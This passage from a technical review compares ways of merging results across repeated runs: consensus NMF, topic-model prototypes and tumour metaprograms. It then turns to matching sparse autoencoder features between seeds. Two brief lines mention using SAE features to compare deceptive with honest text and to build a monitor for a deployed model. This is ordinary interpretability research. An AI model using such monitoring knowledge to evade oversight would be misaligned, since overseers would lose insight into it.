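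They then measured how well each method identified the genes in the activity program. At a false discovery rate of 5%, cNMF found 61% of the true genes and consensus ICA found 57%. Clustering found 56%, even though this version was meant as an upper limit on what any clustering could achieve. It used the true cell types and put cells in a separate activity cluster if they drew at least 40% of their expression from the program.

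A lead of four or five percentage points is modest, and the simulation suited NMF because it built each cell's expected profile as a weighted sum of non-negative programs, which is what NMF assumes. Still, consensus made the results repeatable and also made a method more likely to separate the true programs. The gains were largest for NMF and LDA, whose single runs varied most. With a cutoff of 10% usage, cNMF correctly classified 91% of the cells that ran the activity program and 94% of those that didn't. It also worked on a simulation in which half the cells were doublets.

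The true programs in real data are unknown, but in one experiment the results could be checked against known light exposure. Kotliar and colleagues applied cNMF to 15,011 neurons from the visual cortex of mice that grew up in the dark and then spent zero, one or four hours in the light. They didn't give the algorithm the exposure times. Of the 20 programs it returned, six looked like activity programs, and three of those tracked exposure to light. One of the three resembled a program that cNMF found in a separate study of mice with normal light exposure (correlation 0.645).

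### What every run misses, and what every run repeats

Equal numbers of each cell type are unrealistic, so Kotliar and colleagues repeated the simulation with frequencies from the mouse data, where the most common type made up 21.5% of cells and the rarest 0.6%. cNMF, consensus ICA and a standard clustering algorithm each missed the identity programs of some rare types. When the researchers made the programs more distinct, cNMF and consensus ICA could recover them. Rarity alone therefore didn't prevent recovery, but the methods could miss rare programs that differed only moderately from the others.

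The likely reason is that NMF minimizes the total squared error. In a set of 15,000 cells, a type with a frequency of 0.6% has about 90 cells, and a component devoted to them reduces this error very little. Most runs will use their K components for other programs, and consensus can't restore a program that hardly any run found. Similarly, SAE features match less well between runs when they fire rarely.

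Changing the mix of cells is a partial remedy. To save time and memory, *Single-cell multiregion dissection of Alzheimer’s disease*, a study of gene activity across the brain, reduced its data to 200 cells per major cell type before running cNMF. This also gives rare major types as much weight as common ones, but it doesn't help with rare subtypes within a major type.

The opposite problem is an artifact that every run finds. Kotliar and colleagues applied cNMF to 10,939 cells from the pancreases of four donors and got 16 programs. Several cell types had two programs each, one for cells from donors 1 and 3 and another for cells from donors 2 and 4. Sex may explain part of this split, since donors 1 and 3 were male and the others female, but Kotliar and colleagues recommend correcting for such differences between batches of data before running cNMF. Changing the seed doesn't remove the donor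 differences, because they are in the data that all runs share. The same problem can affect SAE runs trained on the same text.

### Choosing the number of programs

The user has to choose K before the first run. Kotliar and colleagues plot two quantities for a range of values. One is the reconstruction error of the consensus solution. The other is stability, which they measure with the silhouette score. For a component whose average distance is a to the others in its cluster and b to those in the nearest other cluster, the score is

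s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all components is close to 1 if the runs form tight, well-separated clusters. They also check how much of the variation each successive principal component explains, as a rough guide to the number of dimensions in the data.

They advise against choosing K by highest stability alone. In their experience this "can frequently miss true biological signal", and it would have given the wrong K in their own simulation, where the correct K was 14. A plausible reason is that, as in clustering, all runs may merge the same programs when K is too small. By contrast, *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions* uses staNMF, which selects K through a stability analysis.

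The results don't seem to depend heavily on the exact value of K. When Kotliar and colleagues varied K by up to four in either direction, each step up or down added or removed about one program. For values above their chosen K, they found approximate matches for all the original programs, with correlations over 0.7.

Chapple, Liu and colleagues (2024) took this further in *An integrated single-cell RNA-seq map of human neuroblastoma tumors and preclinical models*, a study of a childhood cancer. Their method, automatic consensus NMF (acNMF), no longer assumes that the best K equals the number of real programs:

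1. Split the cells at random into two halves.
2. Run cNMF separately on each half for many values of K. Chapple and colleagues went from 2 to 200, with 200 NMF runs per value.
3. For each K, compare every program from one half with every program from the other, using the overlap between their lists of top genes. Link the pairs that overlap significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons.
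4. Treat the links as a network and divide it into communities, which are groups of densely linked programs. Each community counts as one replicated program.
5. Plot the number of communities against K and choose the point where the curve bends and levels off. Tune the length of the gene lists so that the curve stays as flat as possible beyond that point.
6. Average the programs in each community.

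On data simulated with Kotliar and colleagues' code, acNMF recovered all 14 true programs at K = 22, but only 13 at K = 14. The surplus components at K = 22 fitted noise that didn't replicate in the other half of the data, so comparing the halves removed them. Fitting too many components and discarding some worked better here than fitting the true number.

acNMF found 41 replicated programs at K = 80 in five tissue samples, four from neuroblastomas and one from a normal adrenal gland. Two of the researchers labeled the programs independently and gave similar labels to 37 of them. This agreement supports the claim that the programs are interpretable, although both researchers worked from the same summary of each program's genes and known markers.

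Splitting the data is a tougher test than changing the seed because it also shows whether a program depends on the particular cells in the sample. But the data are split by cell, so both halves contain cells from every patient. One of the 41 programs appeared only in one high-risk patient's tumor. It may well be real biology, since its genes fit the aggressive growth of such tumors, but a technical fault confined to one sample could also appear in both halves. To rule that out, researchers have to compare programs across patients or datasets.

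Most researchers still choose K by looking at the plots, and they don't all follow the original advice. In *Epigenetic modulation of stromal cell states underpins pathological tissue niches*, a study of connective tissue in Crohn's disease, Koplev, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran NMF 100 times for values of K from 4 to 25 and chose 17 as a compromise between stability and error. In *Single-cell lineage tracing in tumor organoids identifies expansion states*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried 4 to 12 and chose 5, mainly because it had the highest silhouette score, though they also found the five programs compact and easy to interpret. Only 11% of their 24,104 cells came from tumors and the rest came from organoids, so a low K could have hidden tumor-specific programs.

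K can be uncertain even within one study. *A gene-expression module identifies circulating immune cells with enhanced recruitment* reports separate analyses of three batches of cells, with preferred values of 14, 11 and 13. The researchers tried no values above 14, so the best value for the first batch might have been higher. They kept only the nine modules that appeared in all three batches. *DisCP-Atlas*, a catalog of cellular processes in disease, limits K to between 10 and 20 on the grounds that a single optimal value is "rarely biologically unique".

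The outlier filter's threshold, τ, varies just as much. Koplev and colleagues set it to 0.2 for gene activity, which removed 5% of the components. For DNA accessibility data, they used a reimplementation of cNMF with a default of 2.0. Two non-negative vectors of length 1 are at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, so if the reimplementation scales its components to length 1, as the original does, a threshold of 2.0 removes nothing, and only the median protects the result from merges and splits.

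### Which assumptions fail for sparse autoencoders

In cNMF, K is both the number of components in each run and the number of consensus clusters. This makes sense if nearly every run finds the same K programs, but SAE runs vary more than that. In the main GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 features per run, a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, and a small group of features reappeared in almost none. Suppose that K is 3 and that every run finds features A and B, but the third feature is C in half the runs and D in the other half. All four features pass a 30% filter, so k-means has to combine two of them to form three clusters. If a stricter filter left only A and B, k-means would have to split one of them to fill the third cluster.

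The width of an SAE is also a design choice and need not match the true number of features. It makes more sense to let the data determine the number of groups, as acNMF does with its communities. Gerasimov and colleagues do something similar when they pool features from many SAEs and remove near-duplicates. Clustering is also harder for SAEs because there are far more components. With K = 17, 100 runs of NMF give 1,700 components, whereas ten of the GPT-2 SAEs give 163,840. The result of k-means depends on its own random start, and with thousands of clusters it is unlikely to reach the best solution.

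Another difference is that gene programs have no negative weights, while the directions of SAE features do. Two long vectors with independent random entries spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because all their entries are positive. If the entries are equally likely to be positive or negative, the similarity is close to 0. Similarity thresholds from one field therefore don't apply to the other.

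The median is also less suitable. Each column of a gene table is a particular gene, so a median for each gene has a clear meaning. The axes of a model's activation space are often less meaningful, and a median taken axis by axis can change if the space is rotated. In an extreme case, a cluster of three directions along three different axes has a median of zero on every axis, so the merged feature would be zero. The problem is small for tight clusters, but the mean avoids it entirely.

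The refit in step 7 works because cNMF uses far fewer programs than genes. With 17 programs and 2,000 genes, there is normally exactly one best set of usages for each cell. SAEs, however, usually have more features than dimensions, including those trained on models of cell biology. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), for example, trained SAEs with 4,608 features on the 1,152-dimensional activations of Geneformer, a model trained on single-cell data.

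With more features than dimensions, least squares no longer has a unique answer. In the toy SAE from the first section, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.2, 1.6) has an exact reconstruction with coefficients

(1.2(1 − t), 1.6(1 − t), 2t)

for any t between 0 and 1. All of these are non-negative and have zero error, but only t = 1 uses a single feature. The refit therefore needs a sparsity rule to choose among them. Standard NMF has none, and Kotliar and colleagues note that it often gives cells small usages of many programs they probably don't run. This is a nuisance with 17 programs. With 16,384 features it would defeat the purpose of the SAE.

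A merged dictionary also has no encoder of its own. The nearest equivalent to cNMF's refit is sparse coding, which solves a separate problem for each activation x:

minimize ½‖x − Da − d‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ, with all aⱼ ≥ 0

Here D is the merged dictionary, d is its constant vector, a holds the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of refit in *Beyond SAEs*, using synthetic activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each. They trained ordinary SAEs, kept the decoders fixed, and compared the encoders' coefficients with coefficients optimized for each input. For the TopK SAEs, the optimization kept the number of active features at 60.

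| SAE type | True features | Similarity of learned to true directions | Coefficient correlation, encoder | Coefficient correlation, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The refit recovered much of what the encoder had lost when the dictionary was nearly right, but made no difference to the coefficients when the dictionary was wrong. The tests used single-run dictionaries and artificial data in which every feature was equally common, so the gains may be smaller for a merged dictionary on a real model. The refit is also slower than an encoder, because it takes many optimization steps per token instead of one matrix multiplication.

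Choi and colleagues point out that sparse coding also needs sufficiently distinct directions. If a merged dictionary keeps two nearly identical copies of a feature, the refit can divide the coefficient between them in many ways with almost no change in the error.

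## Pooling topics across repeated models and gene programs across datasets

Researchers who extract topics from large text collections have much the same problem as users of cNMF, because their topics change with the seed. Some keep only the most typical run, while others merge the topics from all runs. Cancer researchers have gone further by merging gene programs from different tumors, which also tests whether a program occurs outside the data that first produced it.

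### Why topics change between runs

A topic model uses a fixed number of topics, K, to describe a collection of documents. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most popular kind, a topic is a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. An article about the cost of a new stadium might be 60% sports and 40% city politics. In the comparison with SAEs, documents correspond to cells and topics to gene programs.

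A common way to fit LDA is Gibbs sampling. The program assigns every word in every document to a random topic, then goes through the collection hundreds of times and draws a new topic for each word. For word v in document m, the probability of drawing topic k is proportional to

(n(m, k) + α) × (n(k, v) + η) / (n(k) + Vη)

Here n(m, k) is the number of other words in the document that currently have topic k, n(k, v) is how often word v has topic k elsewhere in the collection, n(k) is the total number of words with topic k, and V is the vocabulary size. The constants α and η keep every probability above zero. Words therefore tend to join topics that are already common in their document and contain other copies of the same word. Groupings that arise by chance at the start reinforce themselves, so another seed can lead to different topics.

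The differences resemble the splits and merges that Kotliar and colleagues saw in NMF. *Thematic Analysis of 18 Years of PERC Proceedings using Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes one LDA run with separate topics for "labs" and "tutorial", and another with a single topic that blends the two. In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017) fitted 100 seven-topic LDA models to 11,527 New York Times articles and recorded each article's dominant topic. No two runs grouped the articles identically. They also compared the top ten words of the sports topic in five of the runs. The words included "football" in three runs and "yankees" in the other two.

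### Keeping the most central run

Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, proposed fitting LDA many times and keeping the run that is most similar, on average, to all the others. They call this run the prototype. The procedure is:

1. Fit LDA R times with different seeds. They recommend at least 50 runs.
2. Reduce each topic to its important words. In their main example, these are the words that make up more than 1/500 of the topic, or about 100 words.
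3. Measure the similarity of two topics with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either.
4. For every pair of runs, pool their topics, cluster them hierarchically, and cut the tree so that each cluster contains, as nearly as possible, one topic from each run.
5. Convert the result into a similarity score for the two runs.
6. Average each run's scores with all the others, and keep the run with the highest average.

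Step 4 penalizes clusters that contain several topics from one run, or none. If cluster g contains tᵣ topics from run r, its disparity is

U(g) = (1/R) Σᵣ |tᵣ − 1| × Σᵣ tᵣ

With four runs, a cluster with one topic from each has a disparity of 0. If one run is missing, the disparity is ¼ × 1 × 3 = 0.75. Merging two perfect clusters would give two topics from each run and a disparity of 1 × 8 = 8, so the algorithm keeps them apart. It works through the tree and splits a branch wherever this lowers the total disparity. The S-CLOP score is 1 minus the ratio of this total to the total when every topic is its own cluster.

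Rieger and colleagues illustrated this with four runs of 50 topics each on articles from USA Today. The algorithm found 61 clusters with a total disparity of 25. If each of the 200 topics were its own cluster, the total would be 150, so the score was 1 − 25/150 = 0.83. When they cut the same tree at a single height, as is usual in hierarchical clustering, the best score was 0.30. A stability figure can therefore depend as much on the matching procedure as on the runs.

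The later paper *LDAPrototype* tested whether prototypes are more reproducible than ordinary runs by repeating the whole selection 100 times, with 100 new runs each time. The average similarity was 0.8425 among ordinary runs and 0.8858 among prototypes, which closes about 27% of the gap to perfect agreement. (The paper's figure of 38% is how much larger the old gap is than the new one.) Choosing runs by how well they predicted the text gave 0.8674, and choosing them by topic coherence, a measure of how often a topic's top words occur together, gave 0.8493. With only ten candidate runs, the prototypes' similarity was still 0.8622.

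The gain doesn't seem to be an artifact of using the same measure to select the prototypes and evaluate them. When the researchers selected by Jaccard similarity but evaluated with cosine similarity, the average still rose from 0.8413 to 0.8748.

A more serious limitation is that S-CLOP has no minimum similarity for a match. *Narrative Shift Detection* (2025), which uses the method to analyze changes in news coverage, interprets the score as the share of topics that are closer to a topic in the other run than to any in their own. Topics within a run usually differ a lot, so even a poor match between runs may count. A score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without a null baseline, and it doesn't mean that 84% of the topics are nearly the same. The study also didn't test whether prototypes have better topics, which would require human judges.

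The main advantage of this method for SAEs is that the chosen run keeps its own encoder, which a merged dictionary lacks. But the run also keeps its unstable features and omits everything that only the other runs found. In the USA Today example, the least typical of the four runs had topics on video games and terrorism with no close counterpart in the other runs, and neither seems to be noise. Selection may also help less with very large dictionaries. A run's average over tens of thousands of features probably varies less between seeds than an average over 50 topics, so the most central SAE might be barely better than the rest.

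### Merging topics from many runs

The alternative is to pool the topics from all runs and look for those that recur. *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs* (2018) clustered 400 topics from 20 runs into 20 groups and ranked the groups by how similar their topics were. The most stable group was about software changes that undo earlier ones, and its topics had their top words in nearly the same order. The clustering didn't require each group to have one topic per run, and a less stable group contained several topics from a single run.

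Belford and colleagues merged topics by applying NMF twice:

1. Run NMF 100 times on the same documents with different seeds.
2. Stack the topics in one table, with a row for each topic and a column for each word. With seven topics per run, the table has 700 rows.
3. Run NMF on this table to get the merged topics.
4. Score each document on each merged topic by multiplying their word weights and adding up the products.

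Unlike cNMF, this method doesn't filter outliers, and step 4 uses a projection instead of a refit. If two merged topics overlap, the words they share therefore count fully toward both. An SAE without its sparsity rule would double-count in the same way.

They also developed a K-fold version that varies the documents. It divides the collection into ten parts at random, leaves out each part in turn, and runs NMF on the rest. Repeating this with ten different divisions gives 100 models. These runs all use a starting point computed from the data, so they differ mainly in which documents they include.

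Belford and colleagues compared five methods on ten collections of news articles, web pages, newsgroup posts and tweets. To test the merged models, they repeated each merging procedure 20 times. Term stability is the average Jaccard index between the top ten words of matched topics, and accuracy is the agreement between each document's dominant topic and its human-assigned category. Averaged over the ten collections, the results were:

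| Method | Term stability | Topic coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, random start | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| NMF, random start | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| NMF, start computed from the data | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Merged NMF, different seeds | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Merged NMF, K-fold | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

Merging made the topics much more stable but otherwise hardly improved them. The five methods did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.118). The K-fold topics were significantly more coherent than LDA's, but not significantly more coherent than ordinary NMF's (p = 0.111).

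A single NMF run from a computed start was almost as stable as the merged result, so most of the gain in stability didn't require merging. Merging helped more on 20-newsgroups, a noisy collection with 20 topics, where the K-fold method had a stability of 0.93 and the computed start 0.81. The K-fold method also took about 100 times as long.

Belford and colleagues warn against "redundant stability". An algorithm that always starts from the same arbitrary numbers will always return the same topics, whether or not they are good. On 1999 New York Times articles, NMF with a computed start was perfectly stable but had the lowest accuracy of the five methods (0.49), while LDA was the least stable and had the highest (0.64).

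The stability of a merged result is also little evidence that the runs behind it agree. The average of 100 dice rolls is far more repeatable than a single roll, even though the individual rolls don't agree. Two consensus dictionaries built from separate sets of SAEs could likewise resemble each other closely while containing features that few individual runs found. To rule this out, researchers need to report how many runs support each merged feature.

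### Metaprograms: gene programs that recur across tumors

The methods described so far merge runs on one dataset. In *Hallmarks of transcriptional intratumour heterogeneity across a thousand tumours*, Gavish, Tyler and colleagues (2023) instead looked for gene programs that recur in different tumors. They gathered single-cell data from 77 studies and analyzed 1,163 samples from 24 types of cancer. In this kind of work, a merged program is called a metaprogram.

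The studies used different laboratory methods, so their raw measurements weren't directly comparable. Gavish and colleagues got around this by running NMF on each tumor separately and comparing only the resulting lists of genes. A program in their analysis describes how the cells of one tumor differ from each other, which is less sensitive to differences between laboratories. The steps were:

1. In each tumor, take the malignant cells and measure each gene relative to its average. Set negative values to zero.
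2. Run NMF with K = 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. This gives 39 programs per tumor, or about 45,000 in total. Represent each program by its top 50 genes.
3. Keep a program only if another value of K gave a similar one in the same tumor, with at least 35 of the 50 genes in common.
4. Of these, keep only programs that share at least 10 genes with a program from another tumor.
5. Within each tumor, rank the remaining programs by their similarity to those in other tumors. Go down the list and drop any program that shares 10 or more genes with one already kept. This left 5,547 programs, or just under five per tumor.
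6. Find the program that shares at least 10 genes with the largest number of others. If there are more than five of these, start a cluster with the program and its closest match. The genes they share, topped up to 50 with the highest-weighted others, form a draft metaprogram.
7. Add the program that overlaps most with the draft, as long as they share at least 10 genes. Update the draft to the genes that occur in the most members, and repeat until no program qualifies. Then start the next cluster. This produced 67 clusters.
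8. Remove clusters that probably reflect poor data or doublets. Also remove those found in only one study, if other studies covered the same type of cancer. This left 41 metaprograms.

3CA's *Methods*, a page on the website of the researchers' cancer cell atlas, justifies steps 3 and 4 on the grounds that the most meaningful programs should recur across both values of K and tumors. The requirement for values of K is strict, but the one for tumors is fairly loose. Two programs can join the same cluster even when 80% of their genes differ. An overlap of 10 genes is still very unlikely to be chance, because two random lists of 50 genes out of 7,000 would share only 0.36 genes on average. The draft also changes as the cluster grows, so it may drift away from the program that started the cluster.

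The single-study rule in step 8 treats absence sensibly. A program found in only one of several studies of a cancer type is suspect, but if no other study examined that type, there was no chance to replicate the program, and its absence from studies of other types is weak evidence against it.

The final 41 clusters contained 3,163 of the 5,547 programs, or 57%, although the paper reports 66%. Gavish and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed rare patterns. They also tested the metaprograms with a different method, which measures gene activity at known positions in a slice of tissue. It detected 28 of the 29 metaprograms from three cancer types.

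Other researchers have adapted the pipeline with different thresholds, which they did not derive from theory. *Acquired genetic and cell-state changes in IDH-mutant glioma progression* uses K from 3 to 10 and reports 12 metaprograms in the malignant cells of a type of brain tumor. *Integrated Multi‐Omics Reveals Cellular States and Microenvironmental Remodeling* uses 100 genes per program for four breast cancer samples and raises the required overlap to 80% within a tumor and 35% across tumors.

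In *Deciphering the tumor ecosystem dynamics undergoing immunochemotherapy therapy across multiple cancer types*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the GeneNMF package to find programs that recurred for K between 6 and 9, then merged them across samples by gene overlap. They named each metaprogram after its closest match in the atlas. This is a quick check against earlier work, but every metaprogram has a closest match, so a match supports replication only if the overlap is also large.

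The rule for how widely a program must occur can matter even more. *Single-cell transcriptomics reveals tumor microenvironment remodeling in hepatocellular carcinoma* found 98 programs in 30 liver cancer samples, then discarded every cluster of programs that covered fewer than half of the samples, which left three metaprograms. Such a rule is good at finding what most tumors have in common, but it also removes any program that distinguishes a minority of patients.

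### Pooling estimates from several studies

Counting the tumors in which a program appears weights every tumor equally, regardless of the quality of its data. Gavish and colleagues included samples with as few as ten malignant cells, and a program from such a sample could count as much as one from a sample with thousands. Classical meta-analysis can give more weight to more precise studies when each study provides a numerical estimate with a standard error.

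The fixed-effect model assumes that all studies estimate the same true value. If study i has estimate yᵢ and standard error sᵢ, its weight and the pooled estimate are

wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and the standard error of ŷ is 1/√(Σ wᵢ). Suppose three studies measure how much a treatment raises the usage of a gene program:

| Study | Estimate | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
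|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | 14.3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 14.3 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25 | 10 |

The fixed-effect estimate is (10 + 30 + 20)/225 = 0.27, with a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.40. Study C's estimate is far outside this interval. To check whether the studies differ by more than their standard errors would lead one to expect, meta-analysts compute

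Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ)²

If all three studies shared one true value, Q would average about 2, the number of studies minus one. Here Q is 10, and a value that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The related measure I² = (Q − 2)/Q suggests that about 80% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies.

The random-effects model allows for such differences by giving each study its own true value, drawn from a distribution with variance τ² (unrelated to the threshold τ in cNMF). A common estimate for n studies, due to DerSimonian and Laird, is

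τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σ wᵢ − Σ wᵢ² / Σ wᵢ)

or zero if this is negative. In the example, τ² = 8/133.3 = 0.06. The new weights are 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), which are much more equal, as the table shows. The pooled estimate rises to 0.36 and its standard error to 0.16, for an interval from 0.04 to 0.67.

This interval is for the average effect. The true effects have a standard deviation of √0.06, or about 0.24, so the effect in a fourth study could plausibly be close to zero or as high as 0.8. With only three studies, τ² is also very uncertain. The variation may be more useful here than the average. If study C examined a different type of cancer, for instance, the treatment may work differently for that type.

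Gavish and colleagues also report variation between cancers as a finding, which a single cutoff for recurrence would have hidden. They classed seven metaprograms as general because these were at least moderately frequent in most cancer types. Another 21 occurred in three to 12 types, and 13 in only one or two. The general ones include cell division and the response to low oxygen, while many of the rarest relate to a particular tissue, such as brain or blood.

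For SAEs, yᵢ could be the difference in a matched feature's average coefficient between deceptive and honest text. But the formulas assume independent errors, which SAE runs that share training data don't have.

### Repetition and replication

Repeating an algorithm on the same data measures the algorithm's randomness, so a gene program that is perfectly reproducible across runs can still fail when the finding is tested on new data. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The role of R-loop aberrations in lower-grade gliomas*, checked for both kinds of reproducibility separately. They ran cNMF with 50 repetitions to get reproducible programs, then clustered programs from different tumor samples to find those that recurred.

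The random-effects model shows why more repetitions can't replace new data. Suppose a measurement varies between datasets with variance τ² and between seeds on the same dataset with variance σ². The average over D datasets with R runs each then has variance

τ²/D + σ²/(DR)

Suppose the variance between datasets and the variance between seeds are both 0.06. Averaging ten seeds on one dataset gives a variance of 0.06 + 0.006 = 0.066, while averaging one seed on each of ten datasets gives 0.006 + 0.006 = 0.012 for the same number of runs. Adding more seeds on a single dataset cannot bring the variance below 0.06.

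Replication on different data still needs a baseline from repeated runs on the same data. *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora* (2018) reports that LDA topics changed a lot when the researchers removed even a small fraction of the documents. The topics may depend heavily on particular documents, but part of the change may come from the seed, since LDA topics also change when only the seed does. Separating the two effects would require refitting the full collection with new seeds and measuring how much more the topics change when documents are removed.

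The SAE comparisons in the first section are all repetitions. Besides the seed, researchers could change the text, the layer or the model, and each change would test something different:

| What changes | What recurrence would suggest | Why a real feature might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The feature doesn't depend on the random start | Training reached a different local optimum |
| Text from the same source | It doesn't depend on particular passages | It fires too rarely to be learned reliably |
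| Text from another source | It is useful for several kinds of text | The new text may not contain the concept |
| Layer | The model represents it at several stages | The model may compute it later or no longer need it |
| Model | It is common to different models | The other model may not represent the concept |

Training again on new text from the same source is the most direct test of whether a feature is an accident of the training sample. Paulo and Belrose trained on the beginning of the Pile, so a replication could use a later part. The split halves in acNMF serve the same purpose. For text from another source, the single-study rule for metaprograms is a good guide. A feature for Supreme Court citations, for example, should count as missing only if the new text contains enough of those citations.

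Comparisons between models can't rely on the cosine similarity of directions, because activations in different models have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. Gavish and colleagues could compare gene programs across tumors because all tumors have the same genes. Different models can be run on the same text, so the passages that activate a feature most strongly could be used to match features, just as top genes are used to match programs.

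How much replication a feature needs depends on its use. A claim about language models in general needs evidence from several models, but a monitor for one deployed model doesn't, and may need to detect a feature that exists only in that model. The monitor will still process text that wasn't in the SAE's training data, so its features need to be reliable on new text.

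## Matching features between runs and testing the match against chance

To count how often a feature recurs, researchers need a rule for deciding when features from two runs are the same. Topics and gene programs are easy to compare because the words and genes in them have the same names in every run. SAE features can be compared only by their directions and patterns of activity, and the choice of rule greatly affects the result. For one pair of SAEs, 67% of features matched under one rule and 2% under another.

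### Nearest neighbors and one-to-one pairs

The simplest rule pairs each feature in run 1 with the feature in run 2 whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. The two match if the similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Several features in run 1 may match the same feature in run 2. One-to-one matching prevents this by giving every feature its own partner and choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment exactly.

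Suppose each run has three features, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Under the nearest-neighbor rule, A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B3. All three similarities are above the 0.7 threshold, so every feature of run 1 has a match. Under one-to-one matching, B1 can match only one feature. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves B2 for A2, for a total of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.85 = 2.10. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 2.35, the highest total of the six possible assignments. A1 then counts as unmatched because its similarity to B2 is below 0.7, even though its similarity to B1 is 0.95.

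The better answer depends on the question. Run 1 may have split B1 into two similar features, and the nearest-neighbor rule counts both as found. But the rule gives a different answer starting from run 2, where the nearest neighbor of B2 is A1, at only 0.60, so only two of the three features have a match.

On real SAEs, the two rules nearly always agree. Gerasimov and colleagues divided the number of features that matched under both rules by the number that matched under either, and got 0.978. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of common features under both rules. Where a feature had a closer neighbor than its assigned partner, that neighbor already had a partner, as with A1.

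The rules differ more in running time. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of features, so a dictionary twice as large takes about eight times as long. The 2026 version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that one comparison of two 65,536-feature dictionaries took a few hours on a multi-core processor. That is practical for two or three runs, but comparing every pair among 96 runs would take 4,560 comparisons.

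### Checking the encoder as well

A feature's encoder determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose's rule therefore requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree, in addition to the 0.7 threshold. On Pythia, the average similarity was 0.72 for pairs on which the two matchings agreed and 0.33 for pairs on which they disagreed.

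Agreement between the encoder and decoder matchings means much less without the threshold, because the best available partner may still be a poor one. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared runs on little data with a run on 500 million tokens. For one design trained on 5 million tokens, the two matchings chose the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also reached the 0.7 threshold in both. At 50 million tokens, the shares were 83.5% and 28.9%.

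The examples suggest the threshold is necessary. In one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, an automated description linked one feature to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

The high agreement on partners may also come partly from shared initial weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. Since the order of features is arbitrary and each dictionary has at least 16,384 of them, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Those examples come from ReLU SAEs, so the explanation applies to the other designs only if their runs also shared a seed.

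Paulo and Belrose warn about the same problem in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The Gemma Scope team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so earlier success in matching its features between layers probably depended on the shared seed.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) indicates how large this effect could be. They forced each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, and explained variance fell by only about 6%, so good reconstruction doesn't require directions to move far. If two runs start from the same direction and each moves to a similarity of 0.8 with it, in unrelated ways, the resulting directions will have a similarity of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The pair would fall just below the usual threshold even though the runs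 learned nothing in common.

### Comparing when features fire

A more direct check is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the features' coefficients token by token. Li (2026) constructed an extreme case in which comparing coefficients is essential, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li copied SAEs trained on image models and shuffled the encoder rows among the features, leaving the decoder directions unchanged. Every feature still had a decoder similarity of 1 with its counterpart, but the counterpart now fired according to another feature's encoder.

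Lim and colleagues checked real matches by taking features that had a match in both other runs and correlating their coefficients with those of the matched features. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-most-similar feature in the other run, the nearest neighbor in the same dictionary, and a random feature that fired about equally often. So in these SAEs, a decoder similarity above 0.7 usually identified a feature that fires on the same tokens.

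Two features can have a correlation above 0.90 even if one never fires on some of the inputs that activate the other. In the absorption example from the first section, one run's "dog" feature might fire on every mention of a dog, while another run's skips border collies. Suppose that dogs account for 1% of tokens, border collies for a tenth of those, and that each feature has a coefficient of 1 whenever it fires. Their correlation is then about 0.95.

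Li combines direction and activity in a single error. On each token, a feature adds its coefficient times its direction. The error is the squared difference between what the two features add, summed over all tokens and divided by the squared size of what the original feature adds. For directions of length 1, it equals

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two lists of coefficients, and r is the norm of the matched feature's list divided by the norm of the original's. The error is 0 only if all three are 1. For a given c and ρ, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)².

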